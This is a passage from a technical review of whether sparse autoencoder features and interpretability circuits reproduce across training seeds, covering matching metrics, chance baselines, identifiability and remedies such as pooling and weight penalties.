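k runs over the N other SAEs, and the bracket is 1 if SAE k contains a good enough match and 0 otherwise. There were 96 SAEs, so N was 95. They called a latent stable if p̂ᵢ was at least 0.95 (matches in 91 or more of the other SAEs) and unstable if it was at most 0.05 (matches in four or fewer).

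*Neighbor Crowding* uses similar labels, but its main experiments compare each latent with only two other runs. It calls a latent stable if both runs contain a match and unstable if neither does. A latent that reappears in half of all runs would have a 25% chance of getting each label, so some latents may be labeled stable by chance.

### Checking when the latents are active

Comparing directions requires no data, whereas comparing activity takes a lot of it, as *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) points out. But a decoder direction only describes what a latent adds when it is active. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, measure the rest with activation similarity:

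ρ(i, j) = E[zᵢzⱼ] / √(E[zᵢ²] E[zⱼ²])

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the two latents' values on the same token and E averages over tokens. It is 0 if the latents are never active together and 1 if their values are always proportional. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that either measure can be 1 while the other is 0, even if both SAEs rebuild the activations perfectly.

Suppose one latent in A covers all legal citations, while B has four latents with the same direction, each covering a separate quarter of that activity. Each of the four has a cosine of 1 with A's latent but an activation similarity of only √(1/4) = 0.5. Any two of the four have a cosine of 1 with each other but an activation similarity of 0. Conversely, two latents that are always active together but write in perpendicular directions have a high activation similarity but a cosine of 0.

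Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured how much this matters in two vision encoders, which are networks that turn images into vectors. The test works like this:

1. Remove one latent's contribution at a chosen layer, run the later layers, and record the change δ in the encoder's output.
2. Do the same for its one-to-one match in an SAE from another seed, and record the change δ′.
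3. Pass the pair if Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖² is at most 0.25, summing over a set of new images.

In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of the matched pairs passed. Among pairs whose encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7, 59%, 79% and 89% passed. The usual cut-off therefore accepted many pairs whose members had clearly different effects when removed. Li also made copies of SAEs that kept the decoder directions in place but moved the encoder rows to other latents. All 640 pairs then had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none passed.

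The same error, measured at the edited layer instead of the output, equals 1 + r² − 2rcρ, where c is the decoder cosine, ρ the activation similarity and r the ratio of the two latents' overall strengths. If c is 0.7, the error is at least 0.51, even for two latents that are active in exactly the same places. An error of 0.25 or less requires c to be at least 0.87. A cosine of 0.7 is reasonable evidence that two latents are related, but it is too low to justify using one in place of the other.

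The layer error also takes little compute, since it doesn't require running the later layers. Predictions of the full test's outcome based on it were wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on the two cosines. Li added the layer error after scoring the main comparisons, but it was still more accurate than the cosine rule on new images and on a second sample of latents.

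Two features can match only in part. In a tiny model trained on children's stories, Suvorikova and colleagues compared two latents from different seeds that both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". They used optimal transport, a method that distributes each latent's activity over the other dictionary's latents so that the total mismatch is small. It assigned 99% of the first latent's activity to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's activity. The first latent therefore looks like part of the second, but both percentages come from stories about families, so the result could change with other text.

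### Comparing circuits

Within one model there is no need for matching, since head 9.9 is the same head in every analysis. Researchers treat a circuit as a set of heads, or of edges (connections between components), and compare two circuits with the Jaccard index:

J(C₁, C₂) = |C₁ ∩ C₂| / |C₁ ∪ C₂|

If two circuits of 26 heads share 13, they have 39 distinct heads in total, so J is 13/39 = 0.33. This seems low for circuits that share half their heads. J is similar, 10/26 = 0.38, when a circuit of ten heads lies entirely inside a circuit of 26. Makou and colleagues therefore also measure containment, the share of one circuit's edges that appear in the other.

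The index also depends on which parts of a circuit we count. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) compared circuits from two versions of a transformer, one ordinary and one with 75% of its weights held at zero. The two circuits had very similar sets of top-ten heads but little overlap in their connections. However, many heads had tied scores, and when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random instead of by a fixed rule, the overlap between heads fell sharply. Much of the original agreement therefore came from the fixed rule.

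### How much agreement would chance produce?

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, but the best match among thousands of them still has a cosine above zero. For n random directions in d dimensions, the largest cosine is roughly √(2 ln n / d). This gives 0.16 for the 24,576-latent SAE of GPT-2 small, where d is 768. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports a mean maximum cosine of 0.73 for a small model with 128 dimensions. It gives this as 2.44 times the random level, which implies a random level of about 0.30. A score of 0.30 would therefore be well above chance in GPT-2 small but no better than chance in Liu's model. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* recommends reporting every stability score next to its random baseline.

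Random dictionaries are a weak baseline, because activations vary more in some directions than in others and any method fitted to them will pick up that pattern. Peng and colleagues used a stronger baseline, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation. Across datasets, PCA dictionaries shared at most 15% of their directions, with a median of 1%, while SAEs shared 26 to 59%. Li trained SAEs on random data with the same variances and correlations as the real activations, then matched their latents with latents from SAEs trained on the real activations. Only one of the 5,120 matched pairs passed the output test.

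For single neurons, the relevant baseline is a rotated layer. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared models trained from different seeds, so they correlated activity instead of comparing directions. Another model might contain the same information without having any neuron that corresponds to the original one. To allow for this, they multiplied the other model's activations in each layer by a random matrix, which turns every unit into a mixture of neurons. They then calculated an excess correlation for each neuron i:

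ϱᵢ = average over the other models of [maxⱼ corr(i, neuron j) − maxⱼ corr(i, mixture j)]

If a neuron's highest correlation is 0.8 with another neuron and 0.6 with a mixture of neurons, its excess correlation is the difference, only 0.2. Gurnee and colleagues looked for an excess above 0.5, but acknowledged that no threshold is principled.

For circuits, the baseline is the overlap between random circuits of the same size. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) calculates this for attention heads. Two random sets of n heads out of k share n²/k heads on average, and two sets that share X heads have a Jaccard similarity of J = X/(2n − X). Two random sets of 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would share 4.7 heads on average, for a J of about 0.10.

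The overlap we expect by chance can depend heavily on the pool of edges from which we draw random circuits. GPT-2 small has 32,491 possible edges, but *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that only 464 of them ever appeared in 330 circuits for one task. Two random circuits of 200 edges each would share about one edge if drawn from the full pool, for a J of 0.003, and 86 if drawn from the smaller pool, for a J of 0.27. An observed J of 0.3 would be about a hundred times chance with the full pool but barely above chance with the smaller one. The smaller pool may be too strict a baseline, since those edges may keep appearing because the model uses them. Sheng and Fu compromise by drawing edges at random with weights that depend on each edge's score, and the overlap they observed was sometimes close to that baseline.

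### Five ways for parts of two models to correspond

Jaccard indices and decoder cosines don't work directly across model seeds. Trott lists five other ways parts of two models might correspond. Most of the examples below concern induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. For example, after "Harry Potter" has appeared once, they help the model predict "Potter" after the next "Harry".

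| Respect | What would correspond | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The job a part does | Models of many sizes contain induction heads |
| Position | Its layer, or its relative depth | Induction heads tend to sit at similar relative depths |
| Time of emergence | The point in training at which it appears | Several specialised circuits begin to form after 2 to 10 billion tokens |
| Relation to other parts | What it receives from and sends to other parts | Induction heads work with a head that attends to the previous token |
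| Region of weight space | Patterns in its weights | Neurons that recur across seeds typically have large weights and a strongly negative input bias |

The last example comes from Gurnee and colleagues because Trott gives only a template for that kind of claim. A finding can transfer in one respect and fail in another, as the previous-token heads in Pythia transferred in time but not in position. Suppose a retrained GPT-2 small uses head 7.4 to copy the name. If earlier heads still suppress the repeated name, the function and the relations have transferred but the position hasn't. If an MLP suppresses it instead, the relations have changed too, although head 7.4 still copies names.

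Trott considers function the minimum requirement for calling two circuits the same and treats the other four as additional evidence. This seems right, but it depends on how we describe the function. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish what a network computes from the steps it uses, and two networks can sort a list correctly with different algorithms. Attention patterns are even weaker evidence of a shared function. Trott identified the previous-token heads by where they attend, but a head can attend to the previous token without affecting the model's predictions.

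## Do SAE features reappear when only the dictionary seed changes?

Training an SAE twice on the same activations gives two different dictionaries, because training starts from random weights and can reach many different solutions. An ordinary logistic regression, by contrast, gives the same weights each time it is fit to the same patients. Changing only the SAE's starting weights is the mildest test of its features, but many fail it. The published share of features that reappear ranges from under 2% to over 90%, depending on the type of SAE, its training and the rule for matching features.

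### Nine dictionaries for one layer

Paulo and Belrose ran the best-known version of this test. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the sixth MLP of the language model Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens of the model's own training text in the same order. They counted a latent as shared if the encoder and decoder matchings both paired it with the same latent in the other SAE, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. By this rule, two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For the much larger Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each shared 30%.

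An earlier blog post by EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, reported 53% instead of 42%. The post and the paper describe the same layer, dictionary size and amount of text, so the difference gives some idea of how much such a figure can vary between analyses. Even under a looser rule in the post, which dropped the cosine requirement and only required the two matchings to agree, more than 30% of the latents in a 131,000-latent SAE had no counterpart.

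One might hope to find the missing features by training more SAEs. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more, for a total of nine, and about 35% of latents still appeared in only one of them. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of reappearing in each new SAE, the share missing from all eight others would be 0.58⁸, or about 1%. So latents must differ a lot, with some reappearing almost every time and others almost never. The share of one-off latents fell slowly as the number of SAEs grew, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data better than one that falls to zero. Nine runs are not many to extrapolate from, but they suggest that a handful of extra seeds won't produce a complete list of features. (The latents that fail to reappear are not pure noise either, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that they cluster in subspaces that do reappear.)

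Latents that are active more often are more likely to reappear, as Song and colleagues also reported. In the nine SAEs, the most active latents tended to have counterparts in all eight other SAEs, while the least active tended to have none. But many unmatched latents were active more often than the typical latent with eight counterparts, so discarding rarely active latents would still leave some that don't reappear.

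### What raises or lowers the rate

Larger dictionaries agree less across seeds. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, offer a likely reason, although they compared dictionaries of different sizes, not different seeds. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE can have a latent for each of the nine combinations, so a blue square needs to activate only one. Training rewards this because it favours few active latents. If a dictionary has room for only some of the combinations, different seeds could easily leave out different ones.

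Larger dictionaries can share more features in total even when the percentage they share is lower. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* compared dictionaries of several sizes and found that the number of closely matching features grew with size, but the number of unrelated ones grew faster. Paulo and Belrose's figures fit this pattern, since 42% of 32,768 latents is about 14,000 and 30% of 131,000 is about 39,000, though the two figures come from different models.

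Allowing more latents to be active at once also lowers agreement. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, the share of stable latents was 64% with 64 active latents, 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. Longer training raises agreement. The layer matters less. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement in Pythia-160M was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one.

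The type of SAE matters more. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity. This helps to explain two earlier studies in which, according to Paulo and Belrose, more than 90% of GPT-2 latents were shared between seeds. Leask and colleagues and Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*) both used ReLU SAEs. Paulo and Belrose add that the dictionaries in both studies were smaller than theirs, but size is probably the weaker explanation for Braun and colleagues' result. Their dictionaries started with 46,080 latents, and the standard SAE they examined most closely still used about 26,000, close to the 32,768 in Pythia-160M.

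An L1 penalty doesn't guarantee agreement between seeds. Braun and colleagues also trained SAEs to preserve the model's output instead of rebuilding its activations. These SAEs had the same ReLU design and kind of penalty, but their features were not robust across seeds.

The studies' results may differ partly because they use different matching rules. Braun and colleagues measured agreement by maximum cosine between decoder directions, which ignores the encoder. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, 48% of the latents in one type of SAE trained on images of handwritten digits had a match by maximum decoder cosine, but fewer than 2% did under Paulo and Belrose's rule.

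Results can differ widely even with similar matching rules. In the same study, fewer than 10% of latents in ordinary TopK SAEs trained on the third layer of Pythia-70M had a decoder match above 0.7. *Neighbor Crowding* reports 64% for the same layer and model, with the same cut-off. The dictionaries differed in size (16,384 latents against 8,192) and in training settings, so it's unclear what caused the gap. A single reproducibility rate for SAEs, or even for one layer of one model, would therefore be misleading.

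Two SAEs can also match because they started from the same random seed. The developers of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it did. The shared seed may explain some of an earlier study's success in using these SAEs to match features between neighbouring layers. Text order can have a similar effect. Paulo and Belrose kept it fixed, as did *Neighbor Crowding*, which warns that this probably makes dictionaries easier to match. Another laboratory that shuffled the text differently might reproduce less than 42% of the features.

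### Readable latents that do not reappear

Paulo and Belrose tested whether the latents that failed to reappear were also the ones that made no sense. They had Llama 3.1 70B write a description of each latent from examples of its activity, then use that description to predict which of 200 new passages activated the latent. Half of the passages did. The detection score is the share of correct predictions, so 0.5 is chance. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the descriptions scored above 0.8.

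Latents that appeared in more SAEs had better scores on average, but many that appeared in only one SAE also scored well. The table shows pairs that the algorithm matched, with detection scores in brackets.

| Similarity | Latent in one SAE | Its partner in the other SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations (0.87) | Characters inside longer words, often not English (0.56) |
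| 0.27 | "The" and other common words in legal language (0.91) | Punctuation and short words between clauses (0.46) |
| 0.44 | Abbreviated places and institutions in legal citations (0.85) | Punctuation marks (0.49) |
| 0.75 | Percent signs after rates and proportions (0.95) | Percent signs after numbers (0.97) |
| 0.97 | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" (0.94) | Adverbs of frequency (0.99) |

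Paulo and Belrose picked the first three pairs for their contrast, so these pairs show that some readable latents appear under only one seed, but not how common such latents are. A researcher who had trained only the first SAE would have had no reason to doubt the Supreme Court latent, because its description predicts its activity well.

The detection score compares a description with one latent in one SAE, so it doesn't measure whether another SAE would contain the same latent. Text contains far more describable patterns than a dictionary has room for, so two dictionaries can each represent thousands of them and still represent different ones.

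In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show that SAE features can be readable without being reproducible across seeds. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some parts held at, or close to, their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated readability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In one version the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, so two such SAEs from different seeds could agree only by chance. With 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions, a direction's closest match in the other SAE would have a cosine of about 0.10.

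Reproducibility can also rise without any gain in readability. *Stable and Steerable* reports that penalizing the size of the SAE's weights raised the share of strictly matched latents in Pythia-70M from under 2% to about 35%, counting only latents that survived training. The average readability score hardly changed, but it covers only latents for which the language model produced a valid description. The model did so for 185 of the 300 latents sampled with the penalty and all 300 without it, so by that count the more reproducible dictionary was harder to describe.

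### Readable latents in models that have learned nothing

A good description doesn't show that the model learned the concept, either. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of the random versions were the original models before any training. For others, the team replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and either replaced or kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input).

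As a control, they kept the trained weights but fed the model a new random vector each time a token appeared. They then sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a language model describe them. The score measured how well the language model could use a description to tell whether the right tokens were highlighted in a passage.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The score separated trained from random models better in Pythia-70M, where the random versions did worse. An older study of one-layer transformers also found a clear difference, so the overlap seems to grow with model size.

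Heap and colleagues suggest that language is already sparse, since most words are absent from most passages, and that a random network largely preserves this sparsity. Such a network still gives each word its own pattern of activations, which an SAE can pick up. In the untrained version of the largest model, one latent was active on the word "papers", and its description mentioned academic papers and court documents. A description like this can score well even though the network has learned nothing about documents.

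Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models with a simple measure of how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models it was generally lower and did not increase with depth, because most latents responded to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that average readability scores can't establish that SAEs find anything of interest in trained models, but not that SAEs find nothing of interest there.

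They did not test whether latents in random models reappear across dictionary seeds. A latent for "papers" might well reappear, since the word is in the training text every time. If so, even perfect agreement across seeds could come from the text rather than from anything the model had learned, so researchers would also need to compare the trained model with a random one.

### Agreement takes longer than reconstruction

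SAE developers usually watch the reconstruction error, but if they stop training when it stops falling, dictionaries from different seeds may not yet agree. Liu tracked both the error and the agreement between seeds, using a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. The error levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), when dictionaries from different seeds were still no more alike than random ones. Their mean maximum cosine kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs before settling at the 0.73 mentioned earlier, 2.44 times the random level.

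In one layer of Pythia-410M, agreement reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level regardless of dictionary size, given enough training. Those dictionaries were not necessarily more alike than the arithmetic model's, because the random levels differ. Pythia-410M has 1,024 dimensions, so the random level for a few thousand latents is only about 0.13, and 4.5 times that is roughly 0.6. In the arithmetic model the random level is about 0.30, so even identical dictionaries would score only 3.3 times that level. The multiple is useful for ruling out chance, but the cosine is a better measure of how similar two dictionaries are.

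Early agreement can also be spurious. Many SAE developers restart latents that have stopped activating, a step called resampling. When Liu did this, agreement jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below that of SAEs trained without resampling. Measuring agreement only at epoch 10 would have made the dictionary look highly reproducible.

Korznikov and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the delay. They found that the error levels off while the decoder directions are still close to their random starting points, and suggest that slightly adjusting random directions is enough to rebuild the activations fairly well. In a test on artificial data with 3,200 known directions, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reach a low error with many different sets of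 directions.

Ghosh and colleagues found a similar gap in Gemma-2-2B when they varied the amount of training data. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already very close to the reference. The share of latents that matched the reference under Paulo and Belrose's rule was still low and rising:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK (a variant of TopK) | ReLU |
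|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

These SAEs may also have started from the same weights as the reference. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe in detail, the latent has the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if they had started from different random weights. With different seeds, the percentages would probably be lower.

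## Why do dictionaries disagree, and can they be made to agree?

Statisticians call a dictionary's directions non-identifiable if other sets of directions would fit equally well even with unlimited data. Reconstruction error alone can never determine a dictionary, and adding the requirement that only a few latents be active does so only under certain conditions.

### The same space from different directions

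Suppose activations have three dimensions, and one dictionary consists of the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Turning the axes by 180 degrees around the diagonal (1, 1, 1) gives a second dictionary:

b₁ = (2/3, 2/3, −1/3)
b₂ = (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)
b₃ = (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

These directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so combinations of them can produce every point in the space, just as combinations of the axes can. But the cosine between any of them and any axis is either 2/3 or −1/3. Both values are below the usual cut-off of 0.7, so the two dictionaries count as having no directions in common.

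Whether training would favour one of them depends on the data:

| Activation | Values on the three axes | Values on b₁, b₂, b₃ |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 1) | 4, 4, 1 | 5, 2, 2 |
| (3, 0, 0) | 3, 0, 0 | 2, 2, −1 |

For (4, 4, 1), both dictionaries need three latents, and both sets of values add up to 9, so neither a cap on active latents nor an L1 penalty favours either one. For (3, 0, 0), the axes need one latent and the other dictionary needs three, including a negative value that most SAEs don't allow. If only one latent may be active, the second dictionary's best approximation is 2b₁, which leaves 5/9 of the activation's squared length unexplained. Training will therefore find the axes if most activations lie along one axis at a time. If all three coordinates are usually present in similar amounts, which dictionary training finds depends on the starting weights.

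*PhysSAE* (2026) points out that infinitely many dictionaries can reconstruct activations equally well and be equally sparse if they have more directions than the activations have dimensions. In the networks it studies, which solve differential equations, matched directions from dictionaries trained with different seeds have a mean cosine of only about 0.35. The paper calls these dictionaries equally valid, which is true of them as solutions to the training problem, but one could still describe the network's computation better than another.

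### When is there only one answer?

Song and colleagues argue that TopK SAEs can escape this ambiguity. They adapt a theorem by which two dictionaries must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their directions, if three conditions hold:

- Both rebuild the data perfectly with at most k active latents.
- No two different combinations of at most k latents produce the same vector. This is the spark condition, and it holds if every set of 2k directions is linearly independent.
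- The data contain enough different combinations of latents.

TopK training encourages good reconstruction with k latents, but the theorem's conditions are far from those of real SAEs. The number of examples it proves sufficient is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k latents. With 16,384 latents and k = 20, that is about 10¹³³, while Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens. Fewer examples might be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Real reconstruction is also imperfect. In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, a typical TopK SAE explained 89% of the variance in the activations.

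Even if every run learned the same dictionary, different runs could activate different latents on the same input. With the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/√2, 1/√2), an SAE that allows two active latents can rebuild (1, 1) from the first two or from the third alone. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that some dictionaries always allow this kind of ambiguity. They also measured it in TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, where the matched directions had a mean cosine of 0.81 but the sets of latents active on a given token had a Jaccard index of 0.40. People label latents by reading the passages that activate them, so two dictionaries with similar directions could still end up with different labels.

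Nelson and colleagues show that the directions and the active latents are nearly unique if the reconstruction error is low, latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations, and the directions involved are close to perpendicular. Researchers can measure the last condition in a trained SAE, so it is more practical than the spark condition.

### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

Gerasimov and colleagues compared 96 dictionaries from TopK SAEs for layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at once. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few latents were near that average. The team classed about half as stable and 8 to 10% as unstable, using cut-offs of 95% and 5%. More training did not remove the unstable group, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

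Gerasimov and colleagues then set stable or unstable latents to zero and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Unstable latents are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones) and have fewer very large values, so the team removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage. The result was the same when they put the damaged reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token. Stable latents therefore carry most of what the model uses on ordinary web text. However, both measures are averages over many tokens, so a latent that matters only in rare passages would barely affect them.

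The two groups' descriptions also differed. Unstable latents often responded to spelling, such as words starting with "wr", while stable ones more often responded to phrases and constructions, such as "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of descriptions of stable ones. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy. So the readable legal latents that Paulo and Belrose found in only one SAE may not be typical of latents that fail to reappear.

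Gerasimov and colleagues also ran the control missing from the work on readable latents in random models. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, some latents still had high readability scores, but few were stable. The trained and random models received the same text, so agreement between seeds must depend on something GPT-2 learned. This is the best evidence so far that stability reflects more than regularities in the text, although it comes from one small architecture.

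### Do unstable latents share a subspace?

The half-turn example suggests that latents may be unstable partly because different SAEs find the same subspace but choose different directions within it. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by measuring how many dimensions the stable and unstable latents effectively span. The unstable latents spanned 59 to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large groups of stable latents. The main directions of one SAE's unstable latents also accounted well for the unstable latents of other SAEs.

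They then built artificial data from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty could point anywhere in the space, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time. Latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the plane itself was recognisable in every run.

This shows that a shared subspace can cause instability, but not that it does so in GPT-2, as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge. The subspace in GPT-2 has about 450 to 500 effective dimensions, while a plane has two. Any dictionaries trained on the same activations will also favour the directions in which those activations vary most, so some overlap is likely whatever causes the instability.

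A later result does not fit this account well. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues tried to predict, without training more SAEs, which latents would reappear in other runs. They measured six properties of each latent in a single SAE for Pythia-70M and fitted a logistic regression. Its AUC was 0.869, compared with 0.610 for activation frequency alone. The best single predictor, with an AUC of 0.816, was crowding, the average cosine between a latent's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. The team excluded latents that reappeared in only one of the two other runs, which made the task somewhat easier.

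Lim and colleagues found that latents in crowded regions were more stable. They had expected them to be less stable, since a crowded region seems to offer many interchangeable choices of direction. One possible explanation is that, with so many latents close together, one could pass the 0.7 cut-off by luck. To check this, they compared when the matched latents were active. The median correlation between a stable latent and its match was 0.90, and it was highest in the most crowded regions. The correlation with the second-best match was close to zero. These results suggest that the matches are real.

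The two findings may still be compatible. Twenty directions in a plane have to be close together, so the artificial data imply that unstable latents should be crowded. But a thousand directions can be almost perpendicular in a subspace of 450 dimensions, so unstable latents in GPT-2 could be isolated and still rotate freely. If so, the artificial data illustrate a real mechanism but with the wrong geometry.

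Lim and colleagues tested the regression in other language models, much as a clinical team would test a risk score in other hospitals. In Pythia-160M its AUC was 0.848, almost as good as the 0.852 of a regression fitted to that model's own latents. In GPT-2 small its AUC was 0.414, worse than guessing, because one of the six properties varied 142 times as much there as in Pythia-70M. Rescaling the six properties to GPT-2's own averages and spreads, which requires no extra SAEs, raised the AUC to 0.772. The method could save a lot of computation within a family of models, but it needs adjusting to a new family before anyone relies on it there.

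### Agreement as a goal

Song and colleagues want researchers to treat agreement between seeds as a standard requirement for SAEs. They argue that nobody can replicate a circuit built from features that don't reappear, and that without agreement people have to label the latents again each time they train a new SAE. They also argue that agreement gives outsiders some reason to trust a dictionary trained on private data they can't inspect. They add that steering, in which researchers add a latent's direction to the activations to change what the model writes, assumes that the latent is a well-defined unit.

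Some researchers see SAE features as just a useful way to divide up activations, and think one run is enough for that. Song and colleagues accept this for exploration but not for claims about causes or safety. The distinction seems right, but it weakens their argument about steering, because a direction that reliably changes a model's behaviour is useful even if no other SAE contains it.

Song and colleagues also argue that the goal is achievable. They report a PW-MCC, the average cosine after one-to-one matching, of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs (0.82 for Pythia-160M and 0.79 for Gemma-2-2B). This isn't directly comparable to the finding that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents, because PW-MCC is an average over matched pairs, not the share of latents that match. A high average can include poorly matched pairs, and in their Pythia dictionaries about 17% of the pairs had a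 cosine below 0.58.

Averaging isn't the whole explanation, however. If only 30% of pairs had a cosine of at least 0.7, the average could not exceed 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79. At least three other differences contribute:

- The 30% counts only latents whose encoder rows match as well, a rule that excluded nearly all the matches in the SAEs for handwritten digits.
- The Llama dictionaries had 131,000 latents and the Pythia ones 16,384, and larger dictionaries tend to agree less.
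- Song and colleagues tried several settings for each type of SAE and reported the one with the highest agreement. For Pythia this was k = 20, the smallest value they tried.

A favourable setting can reach 0.80 on a lenient measure, while one very large dictionary reached 30% on a strict one.

Studies still disagree about which type of SAE is more stable. Song and colleagues' SAEs with an L1 penalty scored only 0.47 on Pythia-160M, while Gerasimov and colleagues found that such SAEs were the most stable type on GPT-2. Song and colleagues' score may be low because many of their latents were rarely or never active, and these matched poorly. If so, the low score is due to details of training, not the L1 penalty itself.

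### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to choose a different kind of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several values of k, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

| Type of SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
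| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

More stable SAEs mostly explain less of the variance, but the trade-off isn't strict. JumpReLU had a third as many unstable latents as the TopK SAE with the same reconstruction, though it needed 93 active latents rather than 80.

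In Jedryszek and Crook's *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, a weight penalty raised the share of strictly matched latents from under 2% to about 35%, but it also killed about 90% of all latents. In the SAEs they examined most closely, 1,699 of 16,384 survived. The number of matched latents therefore grew much less than their share did, from at most about 330 to about 600. Steering succeeded in 13.0% of attempts with the penalty and 6.3% without it, counting only latents that had a usable description. Counting the others as failures would lower the rate with the penalty to 8.0%. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works largely by finding a suitable dictionary size, but they did not run the obvious test of comparing it with an ordinary SAE of about 1,700 latents.

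An archetypal SAE anchors its directions to the data by keeping each one close to weighted averages of real activations, which limits the solutions training can reach. The method made dictionaries more stable in vision models, but when Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text, they could not get competitive reconstruction.

Pooling combines several SAEs after training. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents from independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the result. The new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had a higher average readability score (0.850 against 0.818). It did slightly worse on two tests of how selectively removing latents changes what a classifier can read from the activations. The main drawback is having to train extra SAEs, though a modest number was enough.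 Pooling also discards rare latents, some of which may be useful. During the brief extra training, some latents moved back towards directions that reappear less often, so these less common directions probably help reconstruction.

Other methods change how the SAE chooses its active latents. Nelson and colleagues allowed latents to take negative values, so one latent can represent two opposite directions. In Pythia-160M this raised the overlap between active latents from 0.40 to 0.63. Adding a penalty that makes the directions more nearly perpendicular lowered the overlap to 0.53, and then adding a more powerful encoder lowered it to 0.38. The version with all three changes had produced nearly identical results in every run on artificial data, so consistency on artificial data did not reliably predict consistency on real activations.

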